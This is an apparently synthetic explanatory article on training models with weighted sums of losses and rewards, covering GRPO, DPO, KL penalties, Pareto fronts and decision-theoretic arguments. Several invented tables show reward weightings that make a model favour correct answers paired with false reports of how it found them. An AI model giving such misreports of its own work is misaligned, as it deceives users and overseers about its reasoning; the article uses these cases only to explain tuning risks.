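# Training on a weighted sum of losses: trade-offs and tuning risks

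## What it means to train on a weighted sum

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until some measure of error becomes small. That measure is the loss. Developers often want more from a model than one loss can express: a language model should answer correctly, for instance, and should also report honestly when it has guessed. The usual solution is to write one loss for each aim, multiply each by a number and add the results. With losses L₁ to Lₘ and parameters θ, the model then trains on

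L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + wₘLₘ(θ)

Each loss in this formula is a term, the number in front of it is its weight or coefficient, and the whole formula is a weighted sum. Researchers call the method linear scalarization because it turns a list of losses into one number (a scalar). *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the most common way to train one model on several tasks. According to the paper, practitioners set the weights by hand before training, and finding good ones usually takes an exhaustive search.

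### Losses, rewards and gradients

The gradient of a loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the gradient of a weighted sum is w₁∇L₁ + w₂∇L₂ + … + wₘ∇Lₘ. Doubling w₂ doubles L₂'s contribution to the current step. That contribution also depends on the size of ∇L₂, so a term's set weight can differ greatly from its effective weight, which is the share of the update it contributes.

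For language models, the standard loss is the negative log-probability of a reference text. The model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. A reference token with probability 0.9 has a loss of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 nats, and one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats. Developers usually average the loss over tokens.

Reinforcement learning needs no reference text. The model produces an output, and a program, a person or another model then scores it with a number, the reward. In this setting researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns each possible output y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). A policy-gradient method samples outputs, scores them, and follows the average of

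A(y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

where A(y) is the advantage, the amount by which an output scored above or below a baseline. Outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less so. Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy, as OpenAI's *Part 3*, an introduction to policy optimization, explains. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used variant, samples a group of outputs to one prompt and standardises their rewards: A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation. Every token of an output receives the same advantage.

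A KL penalty increases as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model π₀, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. The penalty estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the model's own outputs. An output that is twice as likely as under π₀ contributes 0.69 nats. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), the penalty grows without limit as the model favours outputs that are nearly impossible under π₀, which discourages it from collecting reward with degenerate text.

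A contrastive loss works on pairs, a preferred example y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and pushes them apart, either in probability or in the model's internal representations. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses a well-known version based on probability:

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a fixed constant. The loss starts at ln 2 ≈ 0.69, when the model still equals its reference, and falls as the preferred example becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. It depends only on the gap between the two, so it can fall even as the preferred example becomes less probable, if the rejected one drops faster.

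### A four-term example

Suppose a developer trains a language model on mathematics questions with this objective:

total loss = 1 × correctness + 1 × honesty + 0.1 × contrastive + 1 × policy-gradient

The values below are invented but plausible for the first step of training.

| Term | Weight | What it measures | Unit | Value | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | Negative log-probability of a reference solution | nats per token | 1.20 | 1.20 |
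| Honesty | 1 | Negative log-probability of a truthful sentence on whether the model guessed | nats per token | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Contrastive | 0.1 | How weakly the model prefers a good solution to a bad one, compared with its starting state (DPO) | nats per pair | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Policy-gradient | 1 | Nothing by its value; its gradient favours solutions that an automatic checker accepts (GRPO) | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |

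The total is 2.17, which has no unit of its own because it adds nats per token to nats per pair. The zero in the last row follows from the GRPO formula, which multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the output's current probability to its probability at sampling time. For fresh outputs that ratio is 1, and the advantages within a group average zero, so the printed value is zero when each output counts equally, although its gradient is not. OpenAI warns that the policy-gradient "loss" does not measure performance and that lowering it on one batch usually makes the policy worse; the quantity to watch is average reward. A developer who plots only the total loss will therefore learn almost nothing about the fourth term.

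### Where the addition happens

The four-term example adds losses. Each term has its own gradient, often computed on its own data, and the weights multiply those gradients. A developer could instead treat correctness and honesty as two rewards, add them into one number for each output, and run a single policy-gradient loss on the sum. The developer could also standardise each reward into its own advantage and then add the advantages.

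Moving a goal from a loss to a reward changes the text that the model learns from. The correctness loss raises the probability of a reference solution whether or not the model could have produced it. A correctness reward acts only on solutions that the model samples, so if none of them is right, it gives no direction towards a right one. The move also changes the effect of scaling the weights. Multiplying every loss weight by ten multiplies the gradient by ten, which under plain gradient descent has the same effect as a tenfold learning rate. When GRPO standardises the summed reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor common to all the reward weights, so only their ratios matter.

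The order of adding and standardising rewards also matters. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, works through the smallest case, with two outputs to one prompt and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one output totals 0 and the other 1, GRPO, which adds the rewards first, gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, even though the better output now satisfies both goals. Standardising each reward separately and then adding gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, so the output that satisfies both goals is reinforced more strongly. The paper's method, also called GDPO, does this and applies the weights to the advantages instead of the rewards. It then standardises again across the whole batch so that the advantages do not grow with the number of rewards.

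Another difference appears when rewards have different ranges. In one task, Liu and colleagues scored format as 0 or 1 and correctness from −3 to 3. The next table applies those ranges to four invented answers, with honesty replacing format and both weights set to 1.

| Answer | Correctness reward | Honesty reward | Sum | Advantage if rewards are added | Advantage if advantages are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
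| Right, honest | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Right, dishonest | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Wrong, honest | −3 | 1 | −2 | −0.71 | 0.00 |
| Wrong, dishonest | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.00 | −1.73 |

When the rewards are added, training makes the right but dishonest answer more probable and the wrong but honest one less probable. When the advantages are added, it pushes neither answer up or down. The weights are equal in both columns. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting symbolic music into programs, states more generally that when standardising comes after the sum, rewards that vary a lot can dominate the advantage whatever the weights.

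Adding advantages, however, erases differences of scale that a developer may have intended, and it enlarges a reward that hardly varies within a group until it counts as much as one that varies widely. Some GRPO variants subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. This separates the two cases in the small example (±0.5 against ±1), but the size of the update then depends directly on the raw scale of the rewards and on the contents of the batch, as Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation warns. The trainer is part of TRL, an open-source library for training language models. By default, the trainer gives every reward a weight of 1.0, adds the rewards and then standardises the sum.

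### Weighted sums in common use

Many developers train on weighted sums without thinking of them as such. Jonas Degrave and Ira Korshunova, in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, collected examples from across machine learning, among them these (written here as losses to minimise):

- Weight decay: L₀(θ) + λ Σθ². The added term penalises large parameters, and λ is its weight.
- The variational autoencoder, a model that compresses data x into a code z and reconstructs it: −E[log p(x|z)] + β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)). The first part rewards faithful reconstruction, and the KL term keeps the codes close to a simple prior distribution.
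- The entropy bonus in reinforcement learning: −E[r + αH]. H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, and the bonus keeps the policy from settling on one action too early.

Training from human feedback has the same form. A reward model r learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and the policy minimises −E[r(x,y)] + β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Algorithms differ in where they apply this KL penalty. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method for human feedback, subtracts it from the reward before computing advantages. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does the same, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the formula as reward minus β times KL. GRPO keeps the penalty as a separate loss term beside the advantage. The same β therefore has a different effect in RLOO and GRPO. RLOO in its basic form does not divide by a standard deviation, so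 β weighs the penalty against the raw reward. GRPO divides the reward by its group standard deviation but does not rescale the penalty. If half the answers in a group pass a 0-or-1 checker, that deviation is 0.5, which doubles the reward's weight relative to the penalty. If one in a hundred passes, the weight increases about tenfold.

Practitioners now often set β very low or drop the penalty. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was trained with GRPO and a β of 0.001. Hugging Face's trainer sets β to zero by default because several studies found the penalty unnecessary with GRPO.

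### Hidden weights

Some choices, such as the mixture of data, multiply a term's gradient just as an explicit weight does. If a batch holds 90 reference solutions and 10 honesty examples, and the training code averages the loss over all 100, correctness gets a weight of 0.9 and honesty 0.1, even if the developer meant to weight them equally.

Length has a similar effect. With one solution of 400 tokens and one honesty sentence of 20, averaging the loss within each text and then across the two gives each text half the weight. Averaging over all 420 tokens together gives the honesty sentence less than 5 per cent. Policy-gradient training involves the same choice. The original GRPO formula averages within each output, so each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer is penalised a tenth as much as a token of a 100-token wrong answer. Hugging Face's default averages over the tokens of all outputs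 together, and a third option divides by a fixed maximum length.

The range of a reward also acts as a weight. In the table of four answers, the step from wrong to right counted six times as much as the step from dishonest to honest, only because one scale ran from −3 to 3 and the other from 0 to 1. A constant inside a loss can also act as a weight. Wang and colleagues show that the gradient of the DPO loss contains its own factor β. DPO also sums log-probabilities over tokens, whereas the correctness term averages them. If β is 0.1 and every solution is 400 tokens long, then at the start of training the contrastive term multiplies each token's log-probability gradient by 0.1 (its weight) × 0.1 (β) × 0.5 (the sigmoid's starting value) = 0.005. The correctness term multiplies it by 1/400 = 0.0025. Per token, the term with a weight of 0.1 therefore starts with twice the force of the term with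 a weight of 1, although the pushes on the preferred and rejected solutions partly cancel where the two are similar.

A loss term's effective weight can also change during training. When all outputs in a GRPO group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy-gradient term. As the model improves, it gets every output right in more groups, so the policy-gradient term loses influence even though its coefficient stays at 1.

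### Pareto-optimal solutions and the Pareto front

Choosing weights requires a way to compare models that are better on one goal and worse on another, and the standard tool is Pareto dominance. In the definition Lin and colleagues use, one parameter setting dominates another if none of its losses is higher and at least one is lower. A setting is Pareto-optimal if no other setting dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of loss values that the Pareto-optimal settings reach. For scores, where higher is better, the inequalities reverse.

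The five models below are invented, and each has a score out of 100 on correctness and on honesty.

| Model | Correctness | Honesty | Pareto-optimal among the five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | Yes |
| B | 80 | 75 | Yes |
| C | 68 | 78 | Yes |
| D | 55 | 90 | Yes |
| E | 70 | 70 | No: B is better on both |

Someone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to pick E over B. The definition doesn't rank A, B, C and D against each other, and model A counts as Pareto-optimal even though its honesty score is the lowest in the table. Whether a model is Pareto-optimal also depends on the other candidates. A sixth model with scores of 92 and 80 would dominate A, B and C. In training, the candidates are all the model's possible parameter settings. Nobody can list them all, so a Pareto front plotted from finished training runs is only an estimate of the true one.

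A weighted sum of the scores selects one model from the table. Equal weights select B, with a total of 155. Weighting correctness three times as heavily as honesty selects A, and the reverse weighting selects D. No pair of weights selects C, although no other model in the table dominates it.

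## Theory: which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

Model C in the table of five models loses at every pair of weights because no pair lets it beat both B and D. If the weights add up to 1, C beats B only when the weight on correctness is below 0.20, and it beats D only when that weight is above 0.48. The same can happen to Pareto-optimal parameter settings in training. Whether a weighted sum can reach a given trade-off depends on the shape of the Pareto front.

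### What positive weights guarantee

Suppose that a parameter setting θ* gives the lowest possible value of L = w₁L₁ + … + wₘLₘ, and that every weight is positive. Suppose also that another setting θ′ dominates θ*. By the definition of dominance, Lᵢ(θ′) ≤ Lᵢ(θ*) for every term, and at least one of these inequalities is strict. Multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding them up gives

L(θ′) < L(θ*)

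which contradicts the choice of θ*. No setting dominates θ*, so θ* is Pareto-optimal.

The proof works only if every weight is positive. If a term has weight zero, θ′ could be better on that term alone without changing the sum. The minimiser is then guaranteed only to be a setting that no other setting beats on every term. Even with positive weights, the guarantee applies only to the global minimum, and gradient descent on a neural network may stop somewhere else.

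The converse is false, because some Pareto-optimal settings, such as model C, do not minimise the sum for any choice of weights. A plot with L₁ on the horizontal axis and L₂ on the vertical axis shows why. If L₁ has weight w and L₂ has weight 1 − w, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with slope −w/(1 − w). Minimising the sum means sliding this line towards zero loss until it would no longer touch the set of achievable losses. A point on the line therefore minimises the sum only if no achievable point lies below the line. If a Pareto-optimal point is in a dent of the front, some achievable point lies below the line through it, whatever the slope. The same argument holds for three terms, with a plane in place of the line.

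### Two fronts in numbers

Take a model with one parameter θ between 0 and 1, and let L₁ = θ² and L₂ = (1 − θ)². Its Pareto front is the curve √L₁ + √L₂ = 1, which is convex. The weighted sum wθ² + (1 − w)(1 − θ)² has its minimum at θ = 1 − w, where L₁ = (1 − w)² and L₂ = w². As w goes from 0 to 1, the solution passes through every point of the front.

The front L₁² + L₂² = 1 is concave. At its balanced point, L₁ = L₂ = 0.71, and the weighted sum is 0.71 at every w because the weights add up to 1. The end points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have weighted sums of w and 1 − w, and the smaller of these is at most 0.5. An end point therefore has a lower weighted sum than the balanced point at every weight. The same is true for all other points between the ends, because L₁ + L₂ is greater than 1 there, which makes the weighted sum greater than the smaller weight.

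| Weight on L₁ | Solution on the convex front (L₁, L₂) | Solution on the concave front (L₁, L₂) | Weighted sum at that concave solution | Weighted sum at the balanced concave point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.81, 0.01) | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | (0.49, 0.09) | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | either end | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | (0.09, 0.49) | (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | (0.01, 0.81) | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.71 |

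The shape of a front depends partly on the scale of the losses. If the developer raises both losses in the concave example to the fourth power before adding them, the front becomes √M₁ + √M₂ = 1, where M₁ and M₂ are the new losses. This is the convex front again, so equal weights now select the balanced point. The same parameter settings remain Pareto-optimal, because a lower loss also has a lower fourth power.

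Another alternative to a weighted sum is Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable value on each objective. On the concave front with equal weights, the largest shortfall is 0.35 at the balanced point and 0.5 at either end, so this method selects the balanced point. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that, for reinforcement learning, it can reach every Pareto-optimal policy. However, the maximum has kinks, which make it harder to optimise directly.

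### What gradient descent does on a concave front

Finding the global minimum is a different problem from predicting where a training run ends. Degrave and Korshunova compare gradient descent to a pebble rolling down a tilted plane, where the height is the total loss and the pebble can't cross the Pareto front. Changing a weight changes the tilt. In their account, on a convex front the pebble comes to rest at the same point wherever it starts, and a small change of tilt moves that point slightly. On a concave front, it rolls to one of the two ends. Which end it reaches depends on where it starts, and changing the weight only changes how many starting points lead to each end.

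As a one-parameter example, let θ be an angle between 0° and 90°, with L₁ = sin θ and L₂ = cos θ, which gives the concave front above. The derivative of the weighted sum is w cos θ − (1 − w) sin θ. It is zero where tan θ = w/(1 − w), but the weighted sum is at its maximum there, so gradient descent moves away from that angle. From a smaller angle, it reduces θ until L₁ = 0 and L₂ = 1, and from a larger one, it increases θ until L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 0. If training starts at 40° with w = 0.46, the dividing angle is 40.4° and the run ends with L₁ at zero. Lowering w by just 0.01, to 0.45, moves the dividing angle to 39.3°, and the run from the same start ends with L₂ at zero instead.

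Degrave and Korshunova expect most real fronts to mix convex and concave pieces. For each concave piece, the starting point then determines which of the two neighboring convex pieces training reaches. A developer who adjusts a weight in small steps may see the trade-off shift slightly several times, as expected, and then jump. Degrave and Korshunova think developers often misread the jump as a sign that the weight needs more tuning, because they plot only the total loss. Some developers instead stop training early, which can end a run as it passes a balanced point.

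Their evidence is a constructed example with two losses, and they give no measurements to show that mixed fronts are typical. They also consider it infeasible to map the front of a practical neural network. A loss that is convex in the model's output does not guarantee a convex front, because the front also depends on how the parameters produce that output. In their demonstration, changing the model while keeping the same losses and optimiser turns a convex front into a concave one. They propose putting a limit on one loss instead of weighting it.

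### Linear models with several tasks

Concave fronts also arise in models not designed to have them. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analysed a linear network that predicts k quantities from the same input. A shared layer compresses the input to q numbers, and a separate output layer for each task turns these into a prediction. Each task's loss is a squared error.

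If q is at least k, the shared layer has room for every task to reach the lowest loss a linear model can give it. The front is then a single point, and any positive weights lead there. If q is smaller than k, the tasks compete for the layer's capacity. Hu and colleagues proved results for the two extremes, q = 1 and q = k − 1, where the achievable losses form as many as 2^(k−1) curved surfaces that cross one another. To select a point on one surface, the weights must be proportional to that surface's gradient at the point. Where two surfaces cross, the weights would have to be proportional to both gradients, which is impossible if the gradients point in different directions. Hu and colleagues call this gradient disagreement, which is different from gradient conflict, a term for the directions in which two losses push the parameters.

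For q = 1, a weighted sum can reach the whole front if each task's best linear prediction can be kept or negated so that no two predictions are negatively correlated. Two tasks always meet this condition, because negating one prediction removes a negative correlation. Three tasks fail it if all three pairs are negatively correlated, since every choice of signs leaves at least one negative pair. For q = k − 1, the condition is similar but uses the inverse of the matrix of pairwise products. Hu and colleagues also prove that a weighted sum misses part of the front when the tasks fail the condition, although for more than three tasks the proof assumes that the front is connected and rules out some degenerate cases. If the best predictions are random and independent, with a distribution symmetric around zero, the probability of meeting the condition for q = 1 falls exponentially in k².

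An invented example shows why a weighted sum misses the balanced solution. Suppose that three tasks are equally large, that each pair of best predictions has a correlation of −0.1, and that q = 1. The balanced solution explains 35 per cent of the variation in every task and is Pareto-optimal. Three lopsided solutions each explain 73 per cent of the variation in one task and 18 per cent in each of the others. Averaged over these three solutions, each task gets 36.7 per cent. For any choice of weights, at least one lopsided solution therefore has a weighted average of 36.7 per cent or more, compared with 35 per cent for the balanced solution.

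Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They trained a network with q = 1 on three torque-prediction tasks from SARCOS, a robotics dataset, using 100,000 random sets of weights. The solutions gathered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, where the model fits one or two tasks well, and left a large central region empty. Two versions of the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which recomputes the balance between the gradients at every step, reached that region, but each produced only one solution and gave the user no way to choose another. The experiment shows that the gap exists in a small model on real data. It doesn't show how often developers meet the problem, because the researchers picked tasks that were easy to plot and that fail the test.

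### What follows for large networks

Hu and colleagues also prove that a two-layer non-linear network can fit every training label of every task if its hidden layer has n × k units, where n is the number of examples. The training losses can then all be zero at once, so the front shrinks to one point, which minimizes the weighted sum for any positive weights.

Weights may still matter in large networks. The construction needs a hidden unit for every example in every task, and a developer may end training long before all the losses reach zero. The result also applies only to training loss. Two networks that fit the training data perfectly can behave differently on new inputs, and the weights can affect which of them gradient descent finds.

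Some terms also conflict at any model size. In the proof, each task has its own output layer, whereas the terms in language-model training usually act on the same output probabilities. A KL penalty is zero only when the policy equals its reference model, and the policy can earn more reward only by moving away from that model, so adding parameters doesn't remove the trade-off. A larger model may ease the competition between correctness and honesty, however, because a model can in principle give a right answer and also report truthfully on how it got there.

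The negative result is also limited to linear networks in which all tasks share the same inputs, and it leaves out the widths between the two extremes. Hu and colleagues expect those widths to behave similarly but have no proof, and they don't know whether their methods extend to non-linear networks. There is also no theory of why well-tuned fixed weights match more complex methods in some benchmark studies. Xin and colleagues offered an explanation with one of those studies, but Hu and colleagues argue that it fails when the problem is not convex and so doesn't account for the study's experiments on neural networks. They call for a new explanation. For a large neural network, theory therefore doesn't establish whether a weighted sum reaches the whole front or misses the balanced part.

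### Random policies make the achievable set convex

In reinforcement learning, weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may choose actions at random, according to a 2022 proof by Lu and colleagues that Qiu and colleagues cite. This does not always hold for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation. Qiu and colleagues give an example of a Pareto-optimal deterministic policy that no weights select. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues had argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008) that scalarisation has fundamental limits for finding Pareto-optimal policies, and they supplied three test problems with known fronts.

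This is because expected reward is linear in probabilities. Suppose policy π₁ has average rewards of 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for honesty, and π₂ has 0.5 and 0.9. A policy that follows π₁ with probability t and π₂ otherwise has average rewards of 0.9t + 0.5(1 − t) and 0.5t + 0.9(1 − t). As t goes from 0 to 1, these averages trace the straight line between the two policies. The set of achievable averages therefore contains the line between any two of its points, so it is convex. A convex set has no dents, so a line of constant weighted sum can touch it at any Pareto-optimal point. In decision problems with finitely many situations and actions, the set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) uses the fact that the Pareto front lies on the boundary of this polytope.

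Hu and colleagues propose doing the same in supervised learning, by training two networks and choosing between them at random for each prediction. The expected loss is then a weighted average of the two networks' losses. In the invented three-task case, choosing at random among the lopsided solutions explains 36.7 per cent of each task on average. This is better than the single balanced model, which is no longer Pareto-optimal once random choice is allowed.

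A language model samples its outputs at random, so the convexity argument applies to the set of all its possible policies. But a particular network may be unable to represent some of these policies, and a training algorithm may fail to find others. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) notes that scalarisation functions often approximate the Pareto front poorly in multi-objective reinforcement learning. Convexity removes only one possible cause of this problem.

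### Mixtures and compromises

A policy can average 0.5 on both correctness and honesty in two ways. It may balance the two goals within each answer, or it may give correct but dishonest answers half of the time and honest but wrong answers the other half. A user who reads a single answer would notice the difference.

The next table gives three invented answers to one prompt. The last four columns weight correctness by w and honesty by 1 − w. The probabilities assume a KL penalty with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer the same probability.

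| Answer | Correctness | Honesty | Weighted reward, w = 0.50 | Weighted reward, w = 0.55 | Probability, w = 0.50 | Probability, w = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution, false report of how the model found it | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 38% | 58% |
| No solution, truthful admission of that | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 38% | 21% |
| Partial solution, partly accurate report | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 23% | 21% |

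Without a KL penalty, the partial solution never has the highest weighted reward. At equal weights, the other two answers and every mixture of them tie, so the weights don't determine how often the model gives each answer. At w = 0.55, the best policy gives the first answer every time. According to Qiu and colleagues, weighted sums give poor control like this even when policies are random, because every trade-off on a flat face of the achievable set corresponds to the same weights, and a slight change in the weights moves the solution to a corner.

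A KL penalty makes the change gradual. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r/β), where r is the weighted reward, so a developer can move between the extremes in small steps. The result is still mostly a mixture of the extremes. The third answer becomes the favourite only if its rewards rise relative to the others. If it scored 0.6 on both goals, it would have the highest weighted reward for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. Whether training produces a compromise within each answer therefore depends on how the rewards score such an answer and on whether the model can write a good one.

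### Is the goal itself a weighted sum?

Even if a weighted sum could reach every trade-off, it would be the wrong objective for a developer whose preferences don't have that form. The main theoretical argument that they should have it comes from decision theory. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the starting point, the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for preferences between uncertain prospects:

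- Completeness: for any two prospects, a person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: no outcome is so much more important than another that no probability, however small, could offset it.

Preferences satisfy all four exactly when they amount to maximising the expected value of some number, called utility.

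John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 extends this result to groups. Suppose every member of a group satisfies the axioms, the group's own preferences do too, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. The proof relies on expected utilities being linear in probabilities. The indifference condition means that the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities, and linearity means that this dependence takes the form of a weighted sum. If goals such as correctness and honesty take the place of the members, the theorem becomes an argument for weighted sums in training.

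Indifference is the condition most open to doubt. Suppose one policy's answers are both right and honest half of the time and neither the rest of the time, while another policy alternates between right but dishonest answers and wrong but honest ones. Both average 0.5 on each goal, so every weighted sum ranks them equally. A developer who needs answers that are right and honest at once prefers the first policy. This preference violates Harsanyi's indifference condition but none of the four axioms. A scalar reward (any reward that is a single number) can still express it, for example by giving 1 to answers that meet both goals and 0 to all others, but a weighted sum of the separate rewards cannot.

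*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), the best-known defence of scalar reward, proposes that maximising one reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, for example, would need perception, memory and language to succeed. The paper's strongest example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward for winning. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate objectives and struggled to integrate them. AlphaZero learned to balance them because winning required it. On this view, a single well-chosen reward may work better than many hand-weighted terms. The paper notes that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but it offers no method for choosing the weights.

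*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) replies that linear weights miss concave parts of the front, though this objection is much weaker when policies can be random. It also cites lexicographic preferences, under which one goal has absolute priority and a second goal only breaks ties. A developer who gave honesty this priority would accept no loss of honesty for any gain in correctness. If honesty has a weight of 1,000 and correctness a weight of 1, the weighted sum still rises when average honesty falls by 0.0005 and average correctness rises by 0.6. A larger weight on honesty reduces the loss that a given gain in correctness can offset, but never to zero, because absolute priority violates the continuity axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more broadly that treating every goal as a reward to maximise means rejecting the idea that some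 goals are incomparable or have no common measure.

The best argument in the reply is that keeping rewards separate makes an agent easier to adapt. Vamplew and colleagues describe a self-driving car trained on a single reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If the price of fuel rises sharply, someone has to redesign the reward and retrain the car. A car that keeps the four values separate can learn policies for many weightings in advance and switch between them immediately. They add that the people who set the weights are rarely ethicists or lawyers, often disagree with one another, and are unlikely to get the weights right the first time. With separate values, a developer can also trace a bad decision to a particular trade-off. They concede that these practical concerns do not refute Silver and colleagues' theoretical hypothesis.

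*Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?* (Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues) argues for multi-objective methods but accepts that the utility a user derives from a policy is a single number. It objects to fixing the formula for that number before training. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a new train line that would make a transport system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. A planner could put a price on the view, perhaps from the fall in nearby house prices, but the survey argues that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual alternatives. It therefore recommends computing a set of policies and then letting people choose among them, which takes more computation than training one policy for one set of weights.

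## Theory: how weights turn into behaviour

Even when a weighted sum can reach the trade-off a developer wants, the developer still has to find the right weights. The relative importance of the goals is a poor guide to those weights. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness and sets the weights to 0.75 and 0.25. The resulting model may not behave as the user intended, because its behaviour also depends on the shape of the losses, the KL penalty, the optimiser and how much each reward varies.

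### Weights as exchange rates

At a minimum of w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ where both losses are smooth, the gradient of the sum is zero. A small change in the parameters that moves the losses by ΔL₁ and ΔL₂ therefore leaves the sum almost unchanged:

w₁ΔL₁ + w₂ΔL₂ ≈ 0, so ΔL₂ ≈ −(w₁/w₂)ΔL₁

The ratio of the weight on L₁ to the weight on L₂ sets how much L₂ can rise per unit fall in L₁ before the weighted sum stops improving. On the convex front L₁ = θ², L₂ = (1 − θ)², weights of 0.3 on L₁ and 0.7 on L₂ lead to θ = 0.70. Moving θ to 0.69 lowers L₁ by 0.0139 and raises L₂ by 0.0061. The rise divided by the fall is 0.44, close to the weight ratio of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43.

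The exchange rate between two losses depends on their units. In the four-term example, correctness has a weight of 1 and the contrastive loss a weight of 0.1. With these weights, the developer accepts a rise of 0.1 nats per pair in the contrastive loss whenever this lowers the correctness loss by 0.01 nats per token. Few developers would know offhand whether they want that trade.

An exchange rate also does not determine how much of each loss remains. At θ = 0.70, L₁ is more than five times L₂, although the weights differ only by a factor of 7/3. The same weights would give a different result on a front with a different shape. Where the front has a corner, many exchange rates lead to the same solution. For example, among the five models scored earlier, every correctness weight between 0.38 and 0.71 selects model B.

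Kim and colleagues prove that when two sets of weights are close, the best policy for one is nearly optimal for the other. They use this to cover all possible weightings with a small set of models. But their guarantee is about the value of the weighted objective, and two policies with almost the same value can behave in opposite ways. Without a KL penalty, a slight change of weights can switch the best policy from right but dishonest answers to wrong but honest ones, as the three-answer example showed. At a correctness weight of 0.49, always giving the right but dishonest answer is no longer the best policy, but it still earns 0.49 out of a possible 0.51.

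### The best policy under a KL penalty

The probabilities in the three-answer example came from an exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. To derive it, let r = w₁r₁ + … + wₘrₘ be the weighted reward. For one prompt, the policy π maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where the sums run over all possible outputs y. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Because r = β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes

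−β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, and let π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first part doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so the best policy is

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( Σ wᵢrᵢ(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

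*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

For two answers A and B, Z cancels:

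π\*(A)/π\*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) · exp( [r(A) − r(B)]/β )

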